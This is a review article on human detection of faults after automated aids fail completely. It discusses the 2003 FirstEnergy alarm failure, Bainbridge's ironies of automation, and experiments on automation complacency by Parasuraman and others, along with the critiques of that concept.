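# Human detection performance after a total automation failure: recovery, dependence and the limits of retraining

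## What a total automation failure is, and what was known by 1990

A total automation failure occurs when an automated aid stops doing its task completely, so the people who relied on it must do the task themselves. If the aid's task was finding faults, such as a tripped power line or two aircraft at the same altitude, a person must find every fault from then on. Some early papers call this a catastrophic automation failure. Research on how people cope with failing automation goes back to the late 1960s and 1970s, mostly with pilots in simulators and students at laboratory displays. The practical questions are how many faults people miss once the aid is gone, how far they improve, and how long that takes.

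In one well-documented case, the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company, stopped working without notifying anyone on the afternoon of 14 August 2003. The software was meant to alert the control room when equipment on the network tripped (disconnected itself). The official investigation, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, reconstructed what the operators did next. By 14:25 they had talked on the phone about the failure of three remote consoles. When a neighbouring utility reported that a line had tripped and reconnected at 14:27, the FirstEnergy operator dismissed the information as inaccurate or irrelevant. Between 15:05 and 15:42 three high-voltage lines touched overgrown trees and tripped. Technicians had restarted the main server by 15:08 but did not check with the control room that the alarms were working again, and they first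 heard of the alarm problem at 15:42. Shortly after 16:05 the line failures began to cascade, and within minutes tens of millions of people had no electricity.

Trees caused the line faults, and the operators were not alerted to them because the alarm software had failed. NERC, the grid's reliability body, noted in *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) that no new alarm arrived after 14:14 and that more than 90 minutes passed before the operators began to suspect the software. The Task Force calculated that cutting off 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before 16:05:57 could have averted the blackout.

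### Kinds of failure

An operator who loses an aid may have to notice the loss, find the faults the aid would have found, and correct them. FirstEnergy's operators failed to notice the loss. The difficulty of each step depends on how the aid fails.

An automation miss is a single fault that the aid fails to detect while it otherwise keeps working. The aid looks normal before and after, so the operator catches the fault only if they are already checking the aid's work. In a gradual loss of reliability, the aid might catch nine faults in ten one month and six in ten a few months later. The operator then needs a running estimate of how reliable the aid is, and can form one only by looking for faults the aid has missed.

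If the system announces a total failure, the operator does not have to detect it. In a silent failure, the operator has to infer that the aid has stopped working, often only from the absence of alerts, which is also what a working aid produces when there are no faults. The inference is harder when faults are rarer. Suppose faults occur at random, on average once every ten minutes, and a working aid detects them all. The chance of a half-hour without an alert is then e⁻³, or about 5%, so an attentive operator has good reason to check the aid after one. If faults occur on average once a month, a working aid gives no alerts on about 97% of days, and one more day without an alert is almost no evidence that the aid has failed.

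Pilots had the same difficulty in a 1968 simulator experiment by Vreuls, Barneby, Nichols and Dent, which Gawron (2019) summarises in *Is Something Wrong?*, a review of failure-detection research. The pilots missed 39 of 216 failures in which the autopilot went dead, but only 5 of 216 in which it began to steer slowly off course. Without a caution light, they took an average of about 16 seconds to detect a dead autopilot and about 7 seconds to detect a drifting one. They missed fewer failures when the light was added.

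Researchers still disagree about what counts as an automation failure. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, Skraaning and Jamieson (2024) argued that researchers had defined the term sometimes too narrowly and sometimes too broadly, leaving it unclear which failures could fairly test a theory of human performance. They reviewed three aviation safety events and proposed a taxonomy. An elementary failure is a loss of function caused by a power loss, broken hardware or a programming error. In a systemic failure, the automation may work as designed, but with a faulty sensor reading or in conditions its designers did not plan for. An interaction breakdown occurs when the automation does something its users cannot see or follow, such as entering a hidden mode. They put human and organisational slips, such as switching the aid off by accident, in a separate group.

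The replies raised different issues. Van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024), in *Framing Automation and Human Error*, pointed out that function is what matters to operators, so anything that removes the automation's support is a failure to them. Mumaw (2024), in *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures*, wanted specialists to focus on how the display shows what the automation is doing, whether or not the automation has failed. Cooke, in *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, extended the discussion to systems of many people and many machines. Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, discussed the limits of the concept of automation failure once the system's boundaries expand.

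FirstEnergy's failure fits more than one of these views. The software stalled, which is an elementary failure, but the technicians also restarted a server without telling the control room. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's interim report, *Causes of the August 14th Blackout*, had already found that the company lacked procedures to keep operators aware of whether their monitoring tools worked. The functional view is the most useful for studying recovery, because the operator still has to find the faults, whatever stopped the aid. The mechanism matters mainly because it affects whether the operator learns of the loss. It also limits what the experiments can tell us, since laboratory studies, as Skraaning and Jamieson complained, rely heavily on a sudden, unexplained loss of function, which is only one way that working systems fail.

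### Measuring the loss

The detection rate is the share of faults left to the operator that the operator finds within the time allowed. The manual baseline is the detection rate of comparable people who do the same task without the aid. Recovery is the rise in the detection rate after a failure, measured by how far the rate rises and how long the rise takes.

Suppose 20 faults occur in every ten minutes, and people who have never had the aid find 15 of them, a manual baseline of 75%. Another group has worked with the aid for an hour when it stops. They find 6 faults in the first ten minutes, 10 in the second, and 12 in both the third and fourth, so their detection rate rises from 30% to 50% to 60% and stays there. At their worst they are 45 points below the baseline. They recover 30 of those points within half an hour but remain 15 short. Reporting only that their detection rate doubled would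 hide this shortfall.

The fair baseline is the performance of manual workers at the same point in the session, because they get tired too. The time limit also affects the detection rate, since a fault found one second too late counts as a miss. The rate does not include false reports, which a nervous operator can produce in large numbers.

A low detection rate after a failure can have different causes. The person may not be looking, because other work has taken up the attention that the aid freed. Researchers call poorer detection with an aid than without one "automation complacency" and usually attribute it to reduced monitoring, though they dispute the term. The person may instead be looking but not expecting a failure, and so explain away an odd reading, much as the FirstEnergy operator explained away his neighbour's phone call. Or the person may look and expect trouble but no longer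 have the skill to recognise it.

These causes should produce different patterns of recovery. An operator who was not looking can start looking as soon as they learn that the aid has failed. If the operator did not expect a failure, performance should be worst at the first failure and better at later ones, a pattern known as the first-failure effect. Lost skill should return only with practice, however clearly the failure is announced. In real workplaces, these causes probably occur together. Short laboratory experiments mostly test attention and expectation, because participants who have just learned the task have little skill to lose.

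### Bainbridge's argument

The most influential statement of the problem before 1990 was *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which was mainly about process plants, with examples from the flight deck. Bainbridge argued that designers automate whatever they can work out how to automate and leave the operator an arbitrary collection of remaining tasks. These usually consist of watching the automatic system and taking over when it goes wrong.

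Taking over requires physical skill, which deteriorates without use. An experienced process operator moves a plant to a new setting smoothly with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and oscillates around the target. Bainbridge argued that an experienced operator may become an inexperienced one after a long spell of monitoring. He then struggles to tell whether an odd response comes from a fault in the plant or from his own misjudged action. Yet a takeover is usually needed when something is already wrong and the plant needs unusual handling, so the operator should be more skilled and less busy than average.

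Knowledge suffers in a similar way, because people most easily retrieve what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. They also need a current picture of the plant, which takes time to build. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who must suddenly take over from an automatic system has not had that time to prepare.

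She also did not think that people could be relied on to keep watch. Citing the vigilance experiments of the 1940s and 1950s, she held that nobody can keep effective visual attention on a source where very little happens for more than about half an hour. An automatic alarm must therefore do the monitoring, and she asked who would notice when the alarm itself stopped working properly. Twenty years later, FirstEnergy's operators did not notice that their alarm system had failed. She added that making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Because automatic control can also mask a developing fault by compensating for it until the trend is beyond control, she advised that "automatic systems should fail obviously".

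She suggested that operators maintain their skills through a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or through simulator practice where that was impossible. She noted that simulators cannot reproduce faults nobody has thought of, so training has to teach general strategies. She also suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, whom a later generation could not replace. The most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, might therefore need the greatest investment in training.

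Bainbridge's account of why takeovers should go badly is hard to fault, and the parts about skill drew on observations of real operators. But she was reasoning from related findings, and reported no experiment that counted the faults people found after an aid stopped. She gave reasons to expect a loss of performance but did not estimate how large it would be or how long it would last.

### Watching against doing

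The most relevant experiments in the 1970s compared people who controlled a system by hand with people who watched an autopilot control it, and their results conflicted.

Ephrath and Curry (1977), in *Detection by pilots of system failures during instrument landings*, had pilots land a simulated aircraft in very poor visibility. Gawron reports that 15 professional pilots flew with both axes automatic, one axis manual, or everything manual, in three levels of wind. The pilots detected failures significantly faster in an axis they were monitoring than in one they were flying, and they missed failures only in axes under manual control. Ephrath and Curry state clearly in their abstract that workload was lowest when the pilots only monitored, although Gawron gives the opposite result in the review.

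Wickens and Kessel (1977), in *The Effects of Participatory Mode and Task Workload*, found the opposite for speed. At the University of Illinois, five students either steered a cursor after a moving target or watched an autopilot do it. The stick controlled the cursor through the law (1 − a)/s + a/s², in which the first term sets speed and the second sets acceleration. At unpredictable moments the computer raised a from 0.3 to 0.9, a "failure" that made the cursor sluggish and prone to overshoot. Students had six seconds to respond by pulling a trigger, and those steering did so considerably faster than those watching.

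Wickens and Kessel described the controllers as only slightly less accurate, but their table of individual scores suggests a larger gap. Averaged over the five students, with no side task, the monitors caught about 69% of the changes and the controllers about 48%, though the monitors also had slightly more false alarms.

Kessel and Wickens removed that ambiguity in a second experiment, reported in *The Internal Model*, by dividing 18 students into separate groups so that nobody had practised both roles before the first comparison. The controllers were faster and more accurate than the monitors, and their lead on a combined score was roughly five times as large as in the first experiment. After three days, some students changed roles. Those who had controlled first became better monitors than people who had only monitored. Prior monitoring gave new controllers a small advantage that disappeared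 by the second day of testing. Kessel and Wickens concluded that controlling a system builds a mental model that also helps a person monitor it, while the model built by monitoring is of little use for control. This is the best early evidence for Bainbridge's worry about operators who have only ever monitored machines, though the experiment lasted only a few days and used a cursor task.

Wickens and Kessel suspected that the landing pilots differed because of workload, since flying an approach leaves little attention for anything else. They tested this by having subjects also keep an unstable second cursor centred. Detection got worse in both roles, but the controllers stayed faster. Their earlier version of the study, with three subjects, had found that the controllers' advantage grew under load, but the later experiments did not repeat that result. Keeping a second cursor centred is also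 very different from landing in gusting wind. The failures differed too. In Ephrath's work the computer pushed the aircraft off its path, and a pilot flying by hand can correct such a push without realising that a fault caused it. An autopilot that does not adapt leaves the error on the display for the monitor to see.

Rouse, whom Gawron quotes, offered a sensible compromise in 1981: control helps detection if it supplies cues to the fault and leaves enough spare attention to use them. It is less certain what those cues are. Wickens and Kessel had credited the feel of the stick, but Gawron reports that when they removed the stick's resistance, detection did not get worse.

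These studies have a more basic limit as evidence about total automation failure. The failures were in the vehicle or its controls, and no participant had an aid that found faults for them. The experiments compared watching a system with operating it, so they do not show what happens when people who have relied on a machine to find faults have to find them themselves.

### The 1989 air traffic experiment

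Thackray and Touchstone (1989), in *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, came closer to addressing that question. They worked at the US Federal Aviation Administration, which was planning computer aids to warn air traffic controllers of coming conflicts. The researchers expected people to rely on such an aid and search less.

Forty students with no air traffic training each watched a simulated radar screen for two hours. Sixteen aircraft moved along two flight paths, each labelled with its altitude and speed. Sometimes three Xs replaced an altitude, which signified a broken transponder and was easy to see. Sometimes two aircraft on one path had the same altitude, which a person could find only by comparing numbers. Each of these events lasted 90 seconds, and nine occurred every half-hour. Half the students had an aid that announced matching altitudes.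 It missed two of the 24 matches, one about a quarter of an hour into the session and one near the end. The experimenters had told these students that the aid would probably miss a few and that backing it up was an important part of their job.

When the aid first missed a conflict, the aided students took an average of 28.2 seconds to find it, compared with 14.1 seconds for students who had worked without an aid throughout, a statistically reliable difference. At the second miss, the times were 26.0 and 23.9 seconds, and the difference was not statistically reliable. Over both events, the aided group found 35 of 40 conflicts and the unaided group found 36 of 40. The two groups also gave similar ratings of their attention, boredom and effort. Thackray and Touchstone concluded that their hypothesis had failed, and that complacency might not be a serious problem in fairly short sessions.

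The gap between the groups closed mostly because the unaided students got slower. Their times rose by almost ten seconds between the misses, while the aided students improved by about two. The unaided group's average time for all matching altitudes also rose, from 19.8 seconds in the first hour to 30.4 in the second. These results do not really support the interpretation that the aided students responded slowly at first and then recovered.

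The aided students' times also varied more at the first miss, with a standard deviation of 19 seconds against less than 7 for the others, so a few people were very slow while many were not. All of them still found the conflict within the 90 seconds. Every undetected conflict came in the last half-hour, when 15 of 20 students detected the conflict with the aid and 16 of 20 without it. With one event per person, such a test could easily have missed a true difference of 20 percentage points.

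The easy events complicate Bainbridge's claim about vigilance. Nobody missed a set of Xs in two hours, and the time taken to spot them did not rise reliably. However, she had not been describing a screen as busy as this one. The Xs may also explain much of the null result, because they appeared in the same place as the altitude numbers. Students in both groups kept scanning for the Xs, so they were also looking at the digits that would reveal a conflict. The aid did some of the comparing but gave students no reason to look elsewhere.

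The students had only one task, on a single screen, so they had nothing better to do with the attention the aid freed. Pilots and plant operators ordinarily have several tasks, and when an aid takes over one, they gain something by ignoring that task and giving the time to the rest. Thackray and Touchstone also suggested that their instructions had kept the students unusually alert, and they called for long field studies with rare failures. Their aid missed two conflicts, at most two hours apart, but recovered at once and was otherwise dependable. These were therefore automation misses, and nobody had to carry on without the aid. An experiment in 1992–93 gave people other tasks and then switched the aid off, and it found a much larger loss.

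## The 1992–93 experiment that switched the aid off

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), a short technical report for the US Navy, describes an experiment in which people relied on an imperfect fault-finding aid for 100 minutes and then worked without it for 20. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports the same experiment in a journal, along with a follow-up experiment. Most later debate has been about the first 100 minutes, when the aid was running. The Navy report gives the last 20 minutes only a few sentences, though they are an early direct test of a total automation failure.

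### Three tasks and an imperfect aid

The participants were 24 adults aged 19 to 43. They worked on the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, a simplified flight simulation from NASA's Langley Research Center that researchers still use. Its three tasks run at the same time in separate windows on one screen. The tracking task is to hold a drifting circular target in the centre of its window with a joystick. The fuel task is to keep two main tanks at a set level by pumping fuel from supply tanks. The pumps run at varying speeds and sometimes stop for a minute. The monitoring task is to watch four temperature and pressure gauges.

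Participants always did the tracking and fuel tasks by hand, while the aid monitored the gauges. Each gauge's pointer normally fluctuated around the middle of its scale, but during a malfunction it fluctuated around a higher or lower point. Every ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions at unpredictable moments, four on each gauge. When the aid detected one, a red warning light came on and the computer corrected the fault in four seconds. When the aid missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds from the start of the fault to press the key for that gauge.

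After a correct press, the pointer went straight back to the centre and stayed still for a second and a half, so people knew when they had found a fault. If they did not press the key in time, the computer reset the gauge anyway. Someone looking elsewhere would see no trace of the fault afterwards, and could miss most faults for an hour without any sign of doing badly.

One group had an aid of constant reliability. For half the group, the aid caught 14 of the 16 faults in every block (87.5%) and left two for the person. For the other half, it caught nine (56.25%) and left seven. The variable group's aid alternated between these levels every ten minutes, starting at the high level for half the group and the low level for the rest. Everyone completed four half-hour sessions, or 12 blocks. The researchers switched the aid off for blocks 11 and 12, the last 20 minutes of the final session.

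Before this, participants practised all three tasks by hand for ten minutes. The experimenters asked them to give the tasks equal attention and afterwards gave them feedback on each. The experimenters then told them that the computer would handle the gauges, so they should focus on tracking and fuel. They added that the aid was not completely reliable, and that participants had to supervise it and respond to any malfunction it missed.

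Those two instructions conflict, since every look at the gauges takes attention away from the joystick. They may partly explain why some people found so few faults. But both groups had the same instructions, so the wording cannot explain a difference between them.

### Detection while the aid was running

People with the constant aid found about 33% of the faults it missed, and people with the variable aid found about 82%. The two groups had detected similarly high proportions of faults during manual practice. Their detection rates did not differ reliably in the first ten minutes with the aid, but they did in every later block. According to the 1993 article, the difference became clear at about 20 minutes.

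Parasuraman and colleagues checked several ordinary explanations. Response times did not depend on the aid's reliability, so the variable group was not trading speed for accuracy. The variable group also did not do measurably worse at tracking or fuel management, so its members had not obviously neglected those tasks to watch the gauges. The number of faults does not explain the gap either. Over the ten blocks before the shutdown, a person had 20 faults to find with the 87.5% aid, 70 with the 56.25% aid, and 45, the average of the two, with the alternating aid.

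The researchers had predicted a gap of this kind from the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of *premature cognitive commitment*, a mindset that forms when a person first meets a device in a particular setting and grows stronger each time they meet it again in the same way. Routine, repetition and extremes of workload encourage it. People whose aid behaves the same way for an hour should therefore decide early how good it is and stop testing that judgement, while people whose aid keeps changing should stay more open. If so, the groups should perform equally well at first and then gradually diverge.

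The variable group pulled ahead rather quickly for a process that depends on repetition. It met its first change of reliability at the start of the second block and was already reliably ahead during that block. A single change may be enough to unsettle people. Somebody who finds one or two faults that the automation missed in ten minutes, and then several in the next ten, has good reason to look more often. But half of the variable group experienced the change in the opposite direction.

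The best evidence for Langer's explanation comes from the people whose aid missed seven faults in every block. They had ample evidence that it was poor, yet they did not do reliably better than people whose aid missed two. Parasuraman and colleagues found this surprising and took it to mean that consistency mattered more than the level of reliability. But a real difference could easily have gone undetected, because 24 people in four conditions makes only about six for each version of the aid, and a person with two faults to find could score only 0, 50 or 100% in a block.

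Other researchers later repeated the experiment as closely as they could, again with 24 people. Only the group with the constant 87.5% aid did badly. The group with the constant 56.25% aid found about as many faults as the variable group. There is therefore fairly good support for the claim that people detect faults poorly when an aid is both steady and good, but the claim that steadiness alone causes poor detection is much weaker than it looked in 1993.

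A larger experiment does not fit neatly with these results. In *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019), 96 people monitored several automated displays that were 70%, 85% or 95% reliable, and reliability hardly affected how well they detected failures. But each person monitored displays of all three reliabilities at once, and eye tracking showed that they divided their attention roughly equally among them. They may have formed one habit of looking for the whole screen, in which case the experiment does not show what habit they would form with a single aid.

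Having other tasks to do seems to affect detection more than either property of the aid. In the follow-up experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, monitoring the gauges was the only task, and detection was close to perfect whether reliability was constant or variable. This agrees with Thackray and Touchstone's result from a single radar screen, and it shows that the faults were not too hard to see. In the 2019 experiment, too, detection was poorer when workload was high.

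### After the shutdown

Parasuraman and colleagues described their instructions in some detail and mentioned no announcement of the shutdown, so it was probably a silent failure. Participants could have inferred it when the red warning light stopped coming on. With the 87.5% aid, the light had come on 14 times in ten minutes, or about once every 43 seconds. If faults had arrived at random, that aid, while working, would have gone three minutes without a red light only about 1.5% of the time, compared with about 7% for the 56.25% aid. An attentive person therefore had good grounds for suspicion within a few minutes. But the green light presumably stayed on, as it did whenever the aid missed a fault, and a person busy with the joystick might not notice that the red light had stopped coming on.

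Detection in the constant group rose after the shutdown but did not reach the level of the variable group, and the difference was still statistically reliable in both final blocks. Parasuraman and colleagues graphed the recovery without giving percentages in the text, but their account of combined human and machine detection allows a rough estimate.

The experiment cannot show how far the constant group ended up below the manual baseline, because nobody did all three tasks by hand for two hours. The only manual scores come from the practice period, when everyone was fresh. The constant group's shortfall is therefore measured against other people who had also been using an aid. Tiredness alone is unlikely to explain it, because the variable group was finding more than 80% of its faults after block 4.

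### What person and machine detected together

An airline or a power company cares more about whether a fault is caught than about who catches it. If the aid catches a share *r* of the faults and the person finds a share *d* of those it misses, their joint detection rate is *r* + (1 − *r*)*d*. The table applies this formula to the 16 faults in a block, with *d* set to 33% for the constant group and 82% for the variable group. The rows for the period after the shutdown show what would happen if people kept detecting faults at the same rate as before.

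| Situation | Aid catches | Person finds | Joint detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant aid, 87.5% | 14 | 0.7 of 2 | 14.7 of 16 (92%) |
| Constant aid, 56.25% | 9 | 2.3 of 7 | 11.3 of 16 (71%) |
| Variable aid, high block | 14 | 1.6 of 2 | 15.6 of 16 (98%) |
| Variable aid, low block | 9 | 5.7 of 7 | 14.7 of 16 (92%) |
| Aid off, person detects 33% | 0 | 5.3 of 16 | 5.3 of 16 (33%) |
| Aid off, person detects 82% | 0 | 13.1 of 16 | 13.1 of 16 (82%) |

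While the aid was running, it masked most of the difference between the people. An attentive person with the aid at its worst detected as much, jointly with the aid, as an inattentive person with the aid at its best. Averaged over both levels of reliability, joint detection was about 81% in the constant group and 95% in the variable group, a gap of 14 percentage points, although the people's own detection rates differed by 49 points. After the shutdown, any difference between people appears in full in the result.

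This gives a rough upper limit on the constant group's recovery. Parasuraman and colleagues wrote that the variable group's advantage in combined detection was especially marked after the total failure, which suggests a gap of more than 14 points in the last two blocks. If the variable group was still finding about 82% of the faults, the constant group was finding fewer than about 68%, up from about 33% at the start. Its recovery within 20 minutes was therefore incomplete, and could have been anything from slight to more than half of the loss.

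Parasuraman and colleagues also suggested that the same thing could happen with aids that are between 99% and 100% reliable, though they did not test one. With a 99% aid, a person who finds a third of the faults it misses raises joint detection to 99.3%, and a person who finds 82% of them raises it to 99.8%. A manager who looked only at joint detection would therefore have almost no reason to worry about the first person until the aid stopped.

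### Other explanations for the partial recovery

Switching off the aid also raised the number of faults left for the person to detect from two or seven per block to 16. People generally detect frequent signals better than rare ones, so the extra faults could have improved detection even among people who never realised that the aid was off.

A participant with the 87.5% aid who looks at the gauges every 30 seconds would catch about one in three of the faults the aid misses, because each fault lasts ten seconds. The aid misses two faults per block, so this person would find one about every 15 minutes. After the shutdown, they would find one about every two minutes with the same habit. Each chance find would give them a reason to look again soon, so detection would rise even if they had no theory about what had happened to the aid.

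This may well explain why the constant group improved, but not why it remained behind the variable group, which faced the same 16 faults. The two groups also had the same average number of faults to find before the shutdown. Something about the 100 minutes before the shutdown still affected the constant group afterwards, perhaps a settled belief that the gauges were under control or just a habit of looking at them less often. The detection counts alone cannot show which it was.

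Small samples weaken the evidence for the recovery more than the evidence for the gap between the groups. A difference of 33% against 82% that recurs in block after block is unlikely to be due to chance, and the later repetition found the same weakness with the constant, highly reliable aid. The evidence for the recovery comes from two blocks and presumably about a dozen people in the constant group. Before the shutdown, half of those people could be judged on only two faults per block, so their starting point is also uncertain.

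Participants did not have to be pilots, and they had practised for only ten minutes. The experiment is therefore a poor test of lost skill, though a better one of attention. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) that automation complacency occurs in both experts and beginners, and that simple practice does not overcome it. Experts might still recover differently once they know the aid has failed, because they would know better where to look.

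The observation period was also too short to show where the constant group's performance would have levelled off. With another hour, the group might have caught up completely. Two ten-minute averages also cannot show whether people improved suddenly, when they realised the aid had failed, or gradually, as they came across more faults.

### Ten-minute spells of automation

In another experiment in the Navy report, people returned to manual work with no lasting loss. Parasuraman and colleagues divided 24 young adults into four groups of six and gave them the same three tasks. Everyone first did all three by hand for ten minutes. For the next ten minutes, the computer took over tracking for one group, the gauges for another and fuel for a third, while the fourth group, which never had automation, did an unrelated reaction-time task. Everyone then did all three tasks by hand for another ten minutes.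 They went through this cycle four times, with rests in between.

People tracked more accurately when the computer handled the gauges or the fuel, and they responded to the gauges faster when it handled one of the other tasks. These benefits generally shrank with practice. When people took the automated task back, their performance did not differ significantly from what it had been before, or from that of the group without automation.

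They had not supervised the computer especially well in the meantime. The experimenters had planted small irregularities in the automated tasks, such as a slow drift of the tracking target, and asked about them after some of the blocks. People reported noticing 50% of the irregularities in tracking, 40% on the gauges and 25% in fuel management. So a person can give an automated task rather little attention for ten minutes and still do it properly when they have to take over again.

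The experiments differed in more than how long the automation ran, so they don't establish that ten minutes of automation is harmless and 100 minutes is not. In the short cycles, the computer disabled the person's controls for the automated task and returned them at the end of a block. This sequence soon became familiar, so people probably knew when the task was theirs again, whereas people in the shutdown experiment probably had to infer it. People in the short cycles had also done the task by hand ten minutes earlier, while those in the shutdown experiment had last had full responsibility for the gauges during practice.

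Six people per group is also too few to rule out a moderate drop in performance. Parasuraman and colleagues called the findings preliminary and left open whether longer periods of automation would have the same result. Still, the comparison makes it less likely that a period of poor supervision alone explains the shutdown results. If it were enough to worsen a person's performance on the task itself, some sign of this should have appeared in the short cycles too.

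### Whether people were right to check so rarely

In 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to treating missed faults as evidence of complacency. Even someone who divides their attention among several tasks in the best possible way will miss some faults. To demonstrate complacency, a researcher would need to show that people looked less often than they should have. The 1993 article relied on counts of detected faults. Moray and Inagaki also disliked the blame that the word carries. As quoted in *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, they wrote that "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design".

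Simple arithmetic supports their case. If people look at the gauges at regular intervals and recognise any fault that is showing, a look every ten seconds finds every fault. A look every 30 seconds finds a third of them, which is about what the constant group achieved. With the 87.5% aid, either rate takes 30 looks for each fault found. The experimenters had asked participants to concentrate on keeping a target centred and pumping fuel, so finding one more fault may not have been worth 30 interruptions.

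The same arithmetic also creates a difficulty for Moray and Inagaki's view. With the 56.25% aid, finding each fault took only about nine looks, so people who weighed effort against benefit should have checked more often and found more faults. They did not find reliably more in the original experiment, but they did in the repetition, so the repetition fits that view better.

The repetition also recorded eye movements, which the original had not measured. People with the constant 87.5% aid went longer between looks at the gauges than people in any other condition. Their gaps lengthened over the first half-hour, then shortened until they were close to everyone else's. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* compared people's looking habits in earlier data with a calculated optimum, which was the same whatever the aid's reliability. People with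 the constant, highly reliable aid fell further short of this optimum than others did, which makes it hard to call their checking optimal. Yet they became more efficient with time, whereas complacency should deepen with more good experience of an aid.

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey replied that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated task for a person's attention, and that it depends on the person, the situation and the automation. This is a substantial concession to Moray and Inagaki, since it makes the operator's attitude only one of several causes. But Parasuraman and Manzey still maintained that the result is poor monitoring, whether or not anyone is to blame.

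Whether the earlier checking was reasonable matters less in a total failure. Looking every 30 seconds may be sensible while a good aid is working. When the aid stops, each look becomes eight times as productive as it was with the 87.5% aid, so looking that rarely becomes a bad habit. A rational operator would change the habit as soon as they learned that the aid had stopped, but not before. The rational account therefore gives no reason to expect a quick recovery from a silent failure.

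### Complacency as a folk concept

Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, criticised the concept of automation complacency itself. It was their main example of a folk model, an everyday idea that researchers treat as a scientific explanation. They argued that such models replace one label with another instead of dividing a broad idea into measurable parts. They also argued that no evidence can refute a folk model, and that people easily extend it to situations it was never meant to cover. They wanted researchers to focus less on inferred states of mind and more on the characteristics of performance.

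Their complaint about labels applies quite well to the 1992 experiment. Parasuraman and colleagues quoted a definition from NASA's manual for coding aviation incidents, in which complacency is a kind of self-satisfaction that may lead to poor vigilance because the person wrongly assumes that all is well. They attributed people's low detection rate to complacency, but their evidence for complacency was that same low rate. They did not measure self-satisfaction or ask people what they assumed. In the later repetition, people did report how much they trusted the aid, and their trust did not differ reliably between the conditions. But the test was weak because it included so few people, and those who trusted the aid more tended to find fewer faults.

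The word "complacency" has spread well beyond automation. Aerossurance cites an analysis by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch of accidents and near misses among track workers since 2005. The most common factor, coded in 75% of cases, was "complacency and over familiarity". Track workers beside a live railway are not monitoring a machine that finds faults for them, so the experiments with gauges do little to explain why they take the risk.

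The experiment could have refuted the idea. Parasuraman and colleagues predicted that the two groups would start level and that the constant group would then fall behind, but the groups could have stayed level, as they did when monitoring was the only task. However, the experiment could not distinguish complacency from other reasons for looking less often, such as a deliberate choice to follow the instruction about tracking and fuel.

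In 2008, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens defended three related concepts against criticism from Dekker and his co-authors: situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is going on), mental workload and trust in automation. They argued that researchers can measure each concept through behaviour, bodily signals and questionnaires, separately from performance, and that the concepts can be refuted. Complacency was not one of the three, although it had been Dekker and Hollnagel's main example, so the reply supports it only indirectly.

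Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 model linked complacency to biased attention and a loss of situation awareness. Dekker responded in *The danger of losing situation awareness* by repeating a warning John Flach had given some 15 years before the model appeared, that such explanations can be circular because they treat lost awareness as both the thing to explain and the evidence for its cause. Eye tracking at least partly avoids this problem, because a researcher can record how often people look at a gauge without knowing how many faults they found. In the repeated experiment, people who left longer gaps between looks tended to find fewer faults, with a correlation of −0.57.

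## Rare failures, manual intervals and a model of recovery, 1993 to 2000

An obvious criticism of the 1992–93 experiment is that its aid was far worse than anything in real use. Even the better version missed two faults every ten minutes, while a pilot or plant operator may go months without seeing a warning system miss anything. This difference could bias the result in either direction. Someone who hardly ever sees an aid fail has less reason to check it. But someone who expects another fault within minutes may not care much about missing one, and might try harder to catch a single important failure.

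### One failure in half an hour

Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) tested rarer failures in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*. Thirty-six people worked with an aid that failed once in each 30-minute session. When they had several tasks to do, 58% detected the failure, compared with 83% in manual practice. When monitoring was the only task, 88% detected it. People were more likely to miss a failure late in the session than early in it.

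Making failures rare therefore did not remove the problem, and competing tasks again made a large difference. The 58% is hard to compare with the 33% that people with the constant aid managed in 1992–93, because the 33% covers 100 minutes of work. The sizes of the gaps are also rough, since even if all 36 people had contributed one observation each to the 58%, the margin of error would be about 16 percentage points either way.

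At the earlier experiment's rate of 48 faults in half an hour, one miss corresponds to a reliability of about 98%, and a real aid might be more reliable than that. It is also unclear why late failures were harder to detect, because people's fatigue and their evidence that the aid works both increase during a session.

A single failure is a good test of how people respond when nothing has recently reminded them that the aid can fail. It cannot show whether their detection recovers, because the aid starts working again and there is no second fault to find.

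It also leaves open what 58% means for an individual. Two possibilities would give the same score on a single failure but imply very different recoveries. Everyone may have looked at the gauges often enough to have a 58% chance of detecting a fault. If the aid then stopped completely, only about 7% of people would miss three faults in a row, and nearly everyone would soon have a reason to be suspicious. Alternatively, 58% of people may have been checking properly while the other 42% had stopped looking, and those 42% could go on missing faults for a long time.

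### Handing the gauges back

If people stop checking because the aid does the work, one remedy is a manual interval, a planned period in which they do the work themselves again. Mouloua, Parasuraman and Molloy tested one in 1993. Two papers from the same laboratory, collected in Morrison's *The Adaptive Function allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program* (1993), appear to report this experiment. *Multi-Task Performance in Computer-Aided Systems*, a later review by Singh, Singh and colleagues, also describes it.

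Eighteen people who were not pilots did the same three tasks as in the shutdown experiment, in three half-hour sessions of three ten-minute blocks each. The aid monitored the gauges and caught 87.5% of the faults. One group had the aid throughout. A second group took over the gauges for block 5, however well they had been doing. In a third group, people took over in block 5 only if they had found fewer than 55% of the faults the aid missed in the first 40 minutes. A tone and an on-screen message warned people 30 seconds before they took over, and they also got a warning before the aid came back.

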